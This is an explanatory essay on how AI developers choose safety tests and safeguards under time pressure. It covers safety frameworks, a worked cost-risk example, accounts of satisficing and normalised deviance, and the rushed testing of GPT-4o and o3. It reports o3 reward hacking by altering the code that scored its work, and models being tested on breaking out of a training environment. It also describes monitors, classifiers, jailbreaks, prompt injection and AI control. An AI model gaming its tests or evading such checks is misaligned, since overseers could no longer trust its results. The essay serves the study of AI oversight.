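# How AI developers choose safety evaluations and safeguards under cost and time pressure

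## What developers choose between, what it costs and who decides

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and release new ones several times a year. Before a release, they run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The results inform decisions about training, using or releasing the model. The companies also add safeguards to make misuse, or unauthorised actions by the model, less likely or less harmful. They are mainly concerned about models helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, evading human control, or greatly speeding up AI research.

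A developer could always run one more safety test or add one more safeguard, but each addition delays launch, uses computing power or scarce experts' time, or makes the product less useful. Developers therefore have to choose. Since 2023 the larger ones have published policies on how they do so, although these policies leave a good deal to judgement.

### Kinds of evaluation

The cheapest evaluation is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program gives the model and scores. Once a benchmark exists, it needs little beyond computing time, and the developer can rerun it on every version of the model. But it measures only a stand-in for the danger. OpenAI begins with automated tests, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The company says there that some of these tests can help rule out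 that a model has reached a dangerous level, but that a high score does not establish that it has. To find out, OpenAI also uses human experts and "resource-intensive" evaluations by third parties.

Even a benchmark takes skilled work, because the developer has to draw out the model's full ability, a step researchers call elicitation. A model that gets one attempt and no room to reason may fail a task it would pass with ten attempts. Anthropic (2026), in the public history of its safety policy, admits that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models as a result.

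In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Good human red-teamers find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a fixed test, but they need expertise in biology or computer security, and their work does not scale the way a benchmark does. Programs can do part of this work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of its training environment. Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

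An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. It comes closer than other evaluations to answering the question a developer has, but it requires volunteers, a comparison group, supervision and, for biology, sometimes a laboratory. Developers do run smaller versions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an organisation that also tests models, mentions that Anthropic used uplift trials with novices to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

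Finally, a developer can let an outside organisation test the model or check its reasoning. This takes calendar time and requires giving outsiders access to confidential systems. OpenAI plans to admit independent evaluators during training, internal use and public release. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that several reviews would run in parallel, some for weeks or months. They would examine, among other things, the model's dangerous capabilities, the most important safeguards and any serious incidents. The testers also have their own expenses, which are discussed later in the case of OpenAI's o3 model.

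### Kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to turn down dangerous requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of answering a question. But it can make the product less useful, because a model trained to refuse someone planning a poisoning may also refuse a toxicology student. Determined users also keep finding jailbreaks.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read the user's request and the main model's answer, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic described a design in which the classifier updates its score as the answer appears, so the user doesn't have to wait for a check of the finished text. Every classifier still adds inference overhead, the extra computing a safeguard uses as a share of the computing needed to run the model, though Anthropic has since greatly reduced it.

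Monitoring looks for misuse or unauthorised behaviour without delaying the answer, so the checks can be slower and more thorough. Developers can also limit the cost by monitoring in stages. Anthropic's 2024 plan outlined a system in which a small, cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Monitoring can still be expensive when the monitored models carry out long tasks with software tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

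Access limits control who may use which abilities. Under Anthropic's plan, an organisation that wanted looser safeguards, for instance for safety testing, would first have to pass a check of its trustworthiness and the benefit of its work. This vetting takes staff time, and the developer loses customers who fail it or don't apply. A developer can also start with a small private release, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts as potentially much less risky than a public one.

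The last kind of safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the other safeguards and run the model without them. Developers therefore encrypt the weights, require more than one person to approve access, and watch for unusual activity, all of which can slow down their own researchers.

Google DeepMind is unusually open about this last cost, which it weighs when setting its security standard, before any team with a launch date starts looking for savings. It uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute, on which higher levels defend against more capable attackers. For a model that could greatly help cyberattackers, Google DeepMind recommends a reinforced version of level 2. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but expects automated defence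 and social adaptation to reduce the harm, and thinks stronger security would probably hold back innovation more than is warranted. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its teams that work on improving AI capabilities, it recommends level 4 despite the cost, but stresses that the whole industry would have to do the same.

### Thresholds, safety frameworks and system cards

Safety frameworks like Google DeepMind's are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In December 2025 METR counted twelve. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

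A developer first works out how somebody could do severe harm with a model, or how a model could do it unprompted. It then sets a threshold at the minimum capabilities the model would need for this to happen, and designs tests to show how close a model is to that threshold. Google DeepMind adds an earlier alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. If a model does reach the dangerous level, the developer has to choose safeguards, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

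Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest example. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first generation and to exempt only trusted users. It also plans continual red-teaming and bug bounties, along with security controls.

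OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's two risk thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development. A Critical rating can therefore delay research as well as sales. Astra was the first model to receive one, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the rating to the model's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

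The three companies' standards depend on words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently", for which they have no agreed number. OpenAI calls its finding on whether a model has reached a threshold a holistic judgement of all the evidence. When Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk, it considers how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies already offer. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if an equally capable public model has few protections. That reasoning is defensible, but it lets the least careful competitor loosen the standard for everyone else. Such flexible standards leave room for satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A developer's safety budget (the time, compute, money or product quality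 it will give up for safety) can then influence what it accepts as good enough.

Outsiders learn what a developer chose mainly from the system card, a report on tests and safeguards that the developer publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, and has promised one every three to six months. Each covers all of the company's public models on a given date, and some internal ones, and Anthropic has to explain in it whether the benefits justify the risks. It may black out sensitive passages in the public version but has to disclose that it has done so.

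### Who signs off a launch

At OpenAI the central body is the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as an internal group of leaders from across the company who recommend what safeguards a model needs. The group can advise approval, ask for more evaluation or call for stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. By November 2026 OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it was released to customers. The company says only that the advisory group "may" review these determinations.

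Some of this is changing. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. That month, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had distributed the work of its preparedness team, which assessed the gravest risks, among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Under either account, executives decide what to do with the evidence that specialists prepare.

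Anthropic names its decision-makers most precisely. Its internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment or development that depends on it should go ahead. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a say in who sits on the board. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by other companies' models, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. Since Risk Reports do not follow the release calendar, the officer must also approve individual deployment decisions.

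Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. A release may go ahead once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but the company does not say in the framework who sits on it. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) identifies the Google DeepMind Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the latest revision but calls its governance section thin and objects to the reliance on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair, because readers cannot tell from the framework whether the people who accept the risk are also waiting for the product.

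It is clearer at OpenAI and Anthropic that the executives with the final say also answer for revenue and schedules. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly to force itself to do work that, in its words, "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. These arrangements make a bad decision harder to hide, but they don't give anyone outside the company a veto.

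### Why time binds

A large developer can get more money and computing power more easily than it can get more time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model typically held the top place on that index for roughly seven weeks. A developer that spends that long on testing may release a model that is no longer the best available.

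The most careful kind of evaluation is slow by comparison. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI assistance in laboratory biology with 153 novices from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. They found no significant difference in how many novices completed the whole series of tasks between those with AI models and those with the internet alone. The trial required laboratory space and supervision for every participant. It took about eight months from the first sessions to publication, long enough for the index to have five successive leaders at the typical rate. A company could move faster by skipping publication, but the laboratory phase alone outlasted a typical model's time at the top, so the results of such a trial would usually arrive when the company was already making decisions about a newer model.

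The frameworks allow for this pace in several ways. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, and repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for safety. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models, and regards an update as unnecessary if it plans to release something more capable within a month. A gap that short is plausible, since OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an update on two GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026, an addendum to the Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

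Developers can also loosen their rules about timing. Anthropic first promised to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, said the extra days had improved elicitation, and lengthened the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. That reasoning is sound for any single round of tests, but the longer interval also meant that more could change between rounds.

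A developer that runs short of time has two other options. The first is to assume the worst, as OpenAI has done by treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. This avoids waiting for a conclusive test, but the developer must then apply safeguards that the model may not need. The second is to delay the release. In November 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. The requirements included safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use) and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

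## Four accounts of how a developer picks safety measures

A developer that neither assumes the worst nor delays has to fit its tests and safeguards into whatever time is left. There are four main accounts of how it picks them. It may get as much safety as its budget allows, stop at something good enough, do whatever satisfies the people watching it, or slowly come to accept risks it would once have refused. Several can be true of one company, or even of one launch, but they predict different responses to an extra week, a cheaper test or a stricter rule.

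To compare the four accounts, suppose a developer rates the risk from a new model at 100 before taking any safety measures. Setting up a classifier takes 2 days and leaves 70% of the risk. An outside red team takes 5 days and leaves 60%, an uplift trial takes 8 days and leaves 50%, and a set of public benchmarks takes 1 day and leaves 95%. The developer can only do one at a time, and each percentage applies to the risk that remains after the previous measures. The classifier and the red team together therefore take 7 days and leave a risk of 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42.

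| Measures | Days | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 1 | 95 |
| Classifier | 2 | 70 |
| Red team | 5 | 60 |
| Classifier and red team | 7 | 42 |
| Uplift trial | 8 | 50 |
| Benchmarks, classifier and red team | 8 | 39.9 |
| Classifier and uplift trial | 10 | 35 |
| Red team and uplift trial | 13 | 30 |
| Classifier, red team and uplift trial | 15 | 21 |

The example is simpler than real cases. It assumes that the developer fixes whatever its tests find, since a test doesn't remove any risk until somebody acts on the result. Real measures also overlap. If the red team mostly finds requests that the classifier would have blocked anyway, the remaining risk after using both is higher than 42. A real uplift trial can also take months, as the laboratory study with 153 novices did.

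### Buying the most safety within a budget

The simplest account assumes that a developer will give up only so much of an AI's usefulness to make it safer, and that it chooses measures by how much safety each one adds relative to the usefulness it sacrifices. Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, sets out these assumptions in its 2026 essay *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*.

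With 10 days available, such a developer picks the classifier and the uplift trial, which leave a remaining risk of 35, the lowest of any combination that fits. The developer has to compare whole combinations to find this one, because choosing measures by how much they reduce risk per day gives a worse result. The classifier cuts the remaining risk by about 16% per day of work, the red team by 10%, the trial by 8% and the benchmarks by 5%. A developer working down that ranking would take the classifier and the red team, have too little time left for the trial, add the benchmarks instead and end up with a remaining risk of 39.9.

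People who want this developer to be safer can try to raise its safety budget from 10 days to 13, which would let it run both the red team and the trial and leave 30. Or they can reduce the time that safety measures take. If the trial took 5 days instead of 8, the developer could get the same result within its original 10 days.

Redwood Research describes two situations in which this way of thinking works. In one, a "rushed reasonable developer" has the same values and beliefs as the person judging it, but circumstances force it to keep going. For example, it might have a competitor a year behind and think that letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Progress in AI capabilities can raise such a developer's safety budget. If each further advance is worth less to it than the last, a developer that is well ahead loses less by spending on safety. The essay predicts that the effect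 will be weaker in practice, because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

In the other situation, "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks than the people trying to influence it do, but those people have some leverage. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit. If the company lets them choose changes up to a fixed total cost, they will choose the ones that do the most good. They also work there, so they can see whether the company keeps its word.

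Whether a safety budget is enough depends on the price of safety, which also changes. Researchers call this price the safety tax, meaning the extra cost of building or running a system safely rather than without regard to safety. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) measures it as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capabilities, so a developer that spends a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities pays a tax of 10%. The rate a developer needs to pay depends on the kind of problem. Builders who have learned to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them in larger buildings at little extra cost. In computer security, by contrast, every advance in the underlying systems gives attackers something new to try. Many problems are a mixture of the two.

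Cotton-Barratt expects the necessary safety tax to start low, rise to a peak and then settle, because a weak technology needs little protection and the research that makes a mature one safe has already been done. Whether developers can agree to do the required safety work probably depends most on how high the peak is, and then on how suddenly it comes. After a large jump in capability, nearly all additional work might have to go into safety for a while.

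If the invented developer's next model started at a risk of 150 instead of 100, the classifier and the trial would leave a risk of 52.5. To get back to 35 or below, the developer would need the classifier, the red team and the trial, which take 15 days. A company that kept spending 10 days on every launch could truthfully say that its effort had not changed, but it would be accepting 50% more risk.

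The budget account makes the strong assumption that the developer knows roughly what each measure achieves and cares about the actual risk. It also treats the budget as one quantity, although money can't always replace time. A company with plenty of money and 3 spare days may buy an expensive classifier and skip a cheap trial that would take longer. Rivals can shorten the time further, a problem that comes up again with Anthropic's pledge to pause. The account is still useful in practice, even where it describes companies badly. According to the essay, staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers, and thinking about costs in this way disciplined its author's own proposals. He also worries that it made him think too much about small improvements and too little about how to change what companies do.

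### Accepting what is good enough

Economists had long assumed that a rational person compares all the options and takes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do this in complex situations. He suggested that they set an aspiration level, the least they will accept, and look at options one at a time until one meets it. For example, someone selling a house gets offers one after another and has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Similarly, a chess player looks for a good move rather than the best one. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play out of roughly 10²⁴ possible.

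Suppose the invented developer wants to get the risk down to 60 or less and works like Simon's chess player. If somebody proposes the uplift trial first, the developer accepts it, spends 8 days and gets the risk down to 50. If somebody proposes the red team first, it spends 5 days and gets the risk down to 60. It never compares the two. The result depends on the order in which the options come up, and Simon admitted he had no theory to predict that order. In a company, the order probably depends on who has a proposal ready and which tests the team ran last time.

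Simon also thought that the aspiration level rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't. A developer that wanted to get down to 40 would find that none of its four measures could do that alone. It might settle for 50 and run the trial, or it might keep its target, search further, and find that the classifier and the trial together leave 35. Simon called a chooser more persistent the more it widens its search instead of lowering its aim. His theory is worrying for safety because the aspiration level will fall furthest for the models that are hardest to make safe. Published safety frameworks should make such a change easier to see, but less so where the standard is a word like "acceptable".

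People often use "satisficing" to mean something else, which is choosing the cheapest adequate option. The developer takes the standard as fixed and looks for the least costly set of measures that meets it. This is a form of optimisation that minimises cost, and it requires as much knowledge of the options as the budget account does. If the developer may leave a risk of up to 60, it will choose the red team alone, which takes 5 days and leaves exactly 60. If the limit is 70, it will choose the classifier alone, which takes 3 days less. The chosen measures can also leave less risk than the limit allows. If the limit is 50, the classifier and the red team together take 7 days and leave 42, which makes them both quicker and safer than the trial.

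This developer responds differently to outside help. If it has 10 days and a bar of 60, it still stops after 5 days. Only a stricter standard will make it do more. Safety technology that takes less time to implement doesn't necessarily make it safer either. If the classifier took 1 day instead of 2, a developer with a bar of 70 would launch a day earlier and still leave 70. A developer that always uses its full 10 days would run the benchmarks on the spare day and reduce 35 to about 33.

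### Why stopping early can make sense

In the example, the developer that optimises leaves a risk of 35, while the one that settles for adequacy leaves 60 or 70. This comparison would be unfair as a criticism of settling, because it assumes the optimiser already knows that an uplift trial halves the risk. A real developer would have to run several of these slow trials to learn that.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of research on when it is better to settle for a good-enough option, which is called satisficing. According to the review, optimisation is the right standard when people know every possible outcome and its probability, and satisficing often does worse in those cases. When people can't list the possible outcomes, nobody can work out the best choice, and a simple rule can do better than a complicated one.

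One of their examples is the online market for used cars, where nearly all dealers start with a high price, keep it for a fixed time and then lower it until the car sells. A standard economic model fitted the average price and the spread of prices, but the simple rule also predicted how dealers changed their prices over time. Dealers with more competitors nearby waited less before each cut, which suggests that they had adapted the rule to their market. For some problems, the exact solution is itself a satisficing rule. Suppose an employer sees applicants in random order and can't go back to an earlier one. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, the employer should look at the first 37% without hiring anyone and then take the first applicant who is better than all of those.

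Choosing safety measures for a new model looks more like a decision with unknown outcomes, because nobody can list all the ways people will misuse the model. Searching for the right measures also takes experts' time. While they compare five ways of testing for biological risk, they are not fixing the weaknesses they already know about.

Waiting also carries risk. Redwood Research separates action risk, the chance that a developer's own AI directly causes a catastrophe, from inaction risk, the chance that somebody else causes one that the developer could have helped prevent. Suppose every day of delay adds 3 points of inaction risk. The classifier and the trial then leave 35 + 30 = 65 points of total risk, and the classifier and the red team leave 42 + 21 = 63. The shorter package is now better, even for a developer that cares only about total risk.

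This argument depends on how many points each day of delay adds. The classifier alone is the best choice only if that number is above 5.6, but nobody can measure it, and the company that estimates it also earns money by launching early. I would also be cautious about the comparison with car dealers. A dealer who sets the wrong price finds out within weeks because the car doesn't sell, whereas a developer whose safeguards are too weak to stop a rare catastrophe may see nothing wrong for years. The evidence in favour of satisficing comes from settings where people get feedback, so it supports quick decisions about ordinary product faults better than quick decisions about biological weapons.

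### When a cheap measure only seems to pass

So far we have assumed that the developer knows whether a measure meets the bar. In practice, the developer has to judge this from imperfect tests, and starting its search with the cheapest options makes mistakes more likely.

Suppose a developer considers three cheap measures, all of them inadequate, and each has an independent 30% chance of looking adequate. The chance that the developer correctly rejects all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In the other 66% of cases, at least one inadequate measure passes, and a developer that stops at the first pass will adopt it without considering the more expensive measure that would have worked. This can happen without anyone cheating, even though each judgement has a 70% chance of being right. With five such measures, the chance of adopting an inadequate one rises to 83%. To keep that chance down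 to 5% with three measures, the developer would have to misjudge each one less than 2% of the time.

The 66% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If the developer judges all three measures with the same faulty test, the errors tend to occur together, and the chance that at least one measure passes could be as low as 30%. But then looking at more measures would not reveal the fault either. A second, independent check on every measure, with the same error rate, would reduce the chance from 66% to about 25%. This check would also take time, and the developer turned to the quick measures because time was short.

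Haste may raise the error rate as well. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a faster pace leads to less scrutiny, and that AI can now write documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. Safety cases and system cards used to be decent evidence that their writers understood the system, but Barrett and colleagues think this may no longer be true. They propose that the person who decides on a launch should write down what they do and don't understand, and be tested on whether they can explain, predict and challenge the case for safety.

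The paper applies the method to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and to the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nobody took the tests it proposes, so it is unclear whether the method would catch a mistaken approval. The paper's warning about pace is also an argument from earlier work, not a measurement. The warning is plausible, but it includes no figure to replace the invented 30%.

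### Satisfying an audience

A developer may also choose measures to satisfy other people, such as its staff, outside assessors, regulators or the public. If these people understand the risks and can check the results, the developer has to reduce the risk to satisfy them, so the budget account still works. Redwood Research thinks the account fails when these people have different beliefs or priorities. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may have little to do with safety.

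In the example, a developer that needs only a visible gesture runs the public benchmarks. It spends 1 day, has some scores to publish and leaves a risk of 95. This is the cynical case, but well-meant choices can also be poor ones. If a regulator has heard good things about uplift trials and requires one before every launch, the developer spends 8 days complying and leaves a risk of 50. With the classifier and the red team, it could have spent 7 days and left 42. The rule would still be a great improvement if the developer would otherwise have run only the benchmarks.

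The distortion depends on the audience. Employees who haven't thought much about the details may object loudly to one omission and miss a worse one. Outside assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their own readers, and the company will then focus on the same things. Lawmakers have to name measures in advance, prefer ones that somebody can verify, and may change them after companies lobby. The EU code of practice and US state laws, discussed later, face these difficulties.

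In principle, a regulator could avoid the problem by limiting the total risk and letting companies decide how to stay under the limit. A writer at Redwood Research doubts that this will happen. He expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover per year, and thinks that a government that believed such a figure would do something much more drastic than argue over the exact limit. He therefore expects inaccurate risk assessments to be a bigger problem than lax limits. This forecast depends on an estimate of the danger that many people would dispute. But inaccurate assessments would be a problem at lower levels of risk too, because a regulator can't reliably enforce a limit on total risk without measuring that risk accurately.

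People who want to influence such a developer need to choose their requests differently, because the measure that reduces risk most per day may be a bad request if outsiders can't tell whether the company has really carried it out. The essay gives this as one reason to favour AI control, which tries to prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad intentions. Outsiders can test these protections more reliably than they can test the system's intentions, so the protections are more likely to work at a company that isn't trying very hard.

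If this account is right, we would expect developers to spend most on measures that appear in a system card or a news report and to economize on those that outsiders can't see. This is hard to test because outsiders have much less information about the second group.

### Drifting away from the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can end up accepting a great deal of risk without anyone deciding to, whereas in the accounts so far somebody makes that decision. Her example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the booster manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F, but the temperature at lift-off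 was 36°F.

A presidential commission concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly taken a chance and had broken rules to launch on time. Vaughan started with the same suspicion, but in the thirteenth month of her research she discovered that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). For example, a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters in the year before the accident. The commission took this to mean that he had ignored the constraint, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and approved an exception.

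The engineers had known for years that the O-rings were being damaged. Each time they found damage, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return then became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and later somewhat more. Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance. Managers and engineers made these decisions together. Even the engineers who objected the night before the launch had until then agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

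Production pressure, the push from schedules and competition to treat safety work as a cause of delay, plays a subtler part in her explanation than in the commission's. NASA's people had learned as engineers to expect compromises between cost, time and safety, so they accepted them as normal rather than weighing safety against the schedule and choosing the schedule. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster. The organisation also filtered out doubt. Arguments that took a whole day at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top level.

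Vaughan notes that engineers normally satisfice, which connects her account to Simon's. But Simon's chooser lowers its standard after failing to find a satisfactory option, whereas NASA lowered its standard after succeeding, and the people involved didn't think they had lowered it.

The invented developer might begin with a bar of 60 and use the red team. Before the next launch the red team is busy, so the developer runs the classifier and writes a careful analysis of why 70 is acceptable, and nothing bad happens. A few launches later it is running only the benchmarks. Suppose a risk of 100 means a 5% chance of a serious accident at each launch. At a risk of 60, the developer has a 74% chance of ten launches without an accident. At 95, it still has a 61% chance. Ten launches without an accident are therefore very weak evidence about which of these risks the developer is taking, although they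 will feel like strong evidence to the people who worked on them.

Several writers have applied the idea to AI. Willison (2025) drew attention to an essay by Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Companies might keep neglecting this weakness because it had not yet caused spectacular damage. Willison describes normalisation as what happens when organisations ignore safety protocols and get away with it. People commonly use the term this way, but this usage leaves out Vaughan's more uncomfortable finding that an organisation can follow its protocols and still have an accident.

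Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) keep that finding central in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare *Challenger* with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and identify four shared mechanisms. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution. People take past success as evidence of safety. Important information fails to reach those who could act on it. Independent overseers gradually become collaborators, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the aviation regulator.

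Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI companies. In their account, competition makes safety tests look like obstacles, a model that causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one, safety teams may not reach the people who decide, and developers write and enforce most of their own rules. The last point is hard to dispute, since developers sign off their own launches. The second, about the burden of proof, is weaker, because they mostly cite theoretical writing from between 2014 and 2018 rather than evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI's newer requirement of a safety case puts the burden, at least on paper, on those who want to launch.

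They acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Investigators can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether strange behaviour by an AI model is a warning or just normal. AI companies also employ people who study these dangers, which NASA and Boeing did to a much smaller extent. And the full record of this kind of drift becomes available only after a disaster. The three cases show how drift can happen, but not how often it ends badly, because all three were chosen from among famous failures and leave out organisations that bent their standards and never had an accident.

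A company that revises its safety rules may be learning rather than drifting. Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell the difference. Learning should produce revisions that follow new information about safety and make capability thresholds more precise or stricter, while drift should produce revisions that follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive. They have not yet made this comparison, and single cases can fit both patterns. Anthropic's switch to less frequent evaluations looks like drift because the company had just missed its own deadline, but avoiding rushed tests was also a sensible technical reason for the change.

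## OpenAI's o3 and shorter testing before release

The time OpenAI allows for safety tests raises the same question of learning or drift. In April 2025, shortly before the company released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that testers now had days for work that had once taken months. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people, some OpenAI staff and the rest outside testers. They said that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 before its 2023 release, and that some of the model's concerning capabilities had come to light only after two months. One person testing o3 called the new pace "reckless".

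Some testers had less than a week for safety tests, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. People quoted in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The company replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

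GPT-4's testing is a demanding standard for judging o3's. OpenAI had never tested a model as capable as GPT-4, while o3's testers could reuse tests from o1 and o3-mini. Shorter testing of a later model may be just as good, depending on what the testers had to leave out and whether a program could do that work instead.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI had already rushed its safety tests for GPT-4o, the Washington Post reported in July 2024. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The testers fitted the framework's evaluations into a single week. Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

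A representative of the preparedness team disagreed, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held dry runs in the preceding weeks and had booked human evaluators in different cities, ready to start as soon as the model was available. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. In April the representative had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

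The fallback plan was a sensible way to handle a fixed date because it gave the company something else to launch if the results were bad. A company without an alternative has more reason to explain bad results away. But the plan could only help if testers could find the problem, and the advisers could recognise it, within a week.

Outside red-teamers had also worked with versions of GPT-4o since early March, about two and a half months before the launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It compiles testing times from system cards and testers' own reports.

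OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future. Less than a year later, people involved in testing o3 made much the same complaint. OpenAI seems to have let its testing standards slip rather than learned from the earlier complaint, although neither article includes evidence that it misjudged how dangerous the model was.

### What OpenAI tested on o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after its Safety Advisory Group determined that the model did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. According to the system card, OpenAI ran automated evaluations throughout training and again on the launch candidates, the versions it was considering for release. METR tested o3 for 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own, which would match if OpenAI was counting working days. Both figures are longer than the few days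 in the Financial Times report, so the complaint can't have applied equally to every tester.

METR did this work on earlier checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is finished. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice because the company might release a model that differed from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. According to the system card, OpenAI also gave outside testers the launch candidates, but METR's published figures come from the earlier checkpoints.

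Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3 cheated on programming tasks, for example by altering the code that scored its work. METR measured the rate on an earlier version of o3 and saw similar results on the released one. This is reassuring about one behaviour in one model, but a late round of training could still change other behaviours, such as how readily the model refuses dangerous requests.

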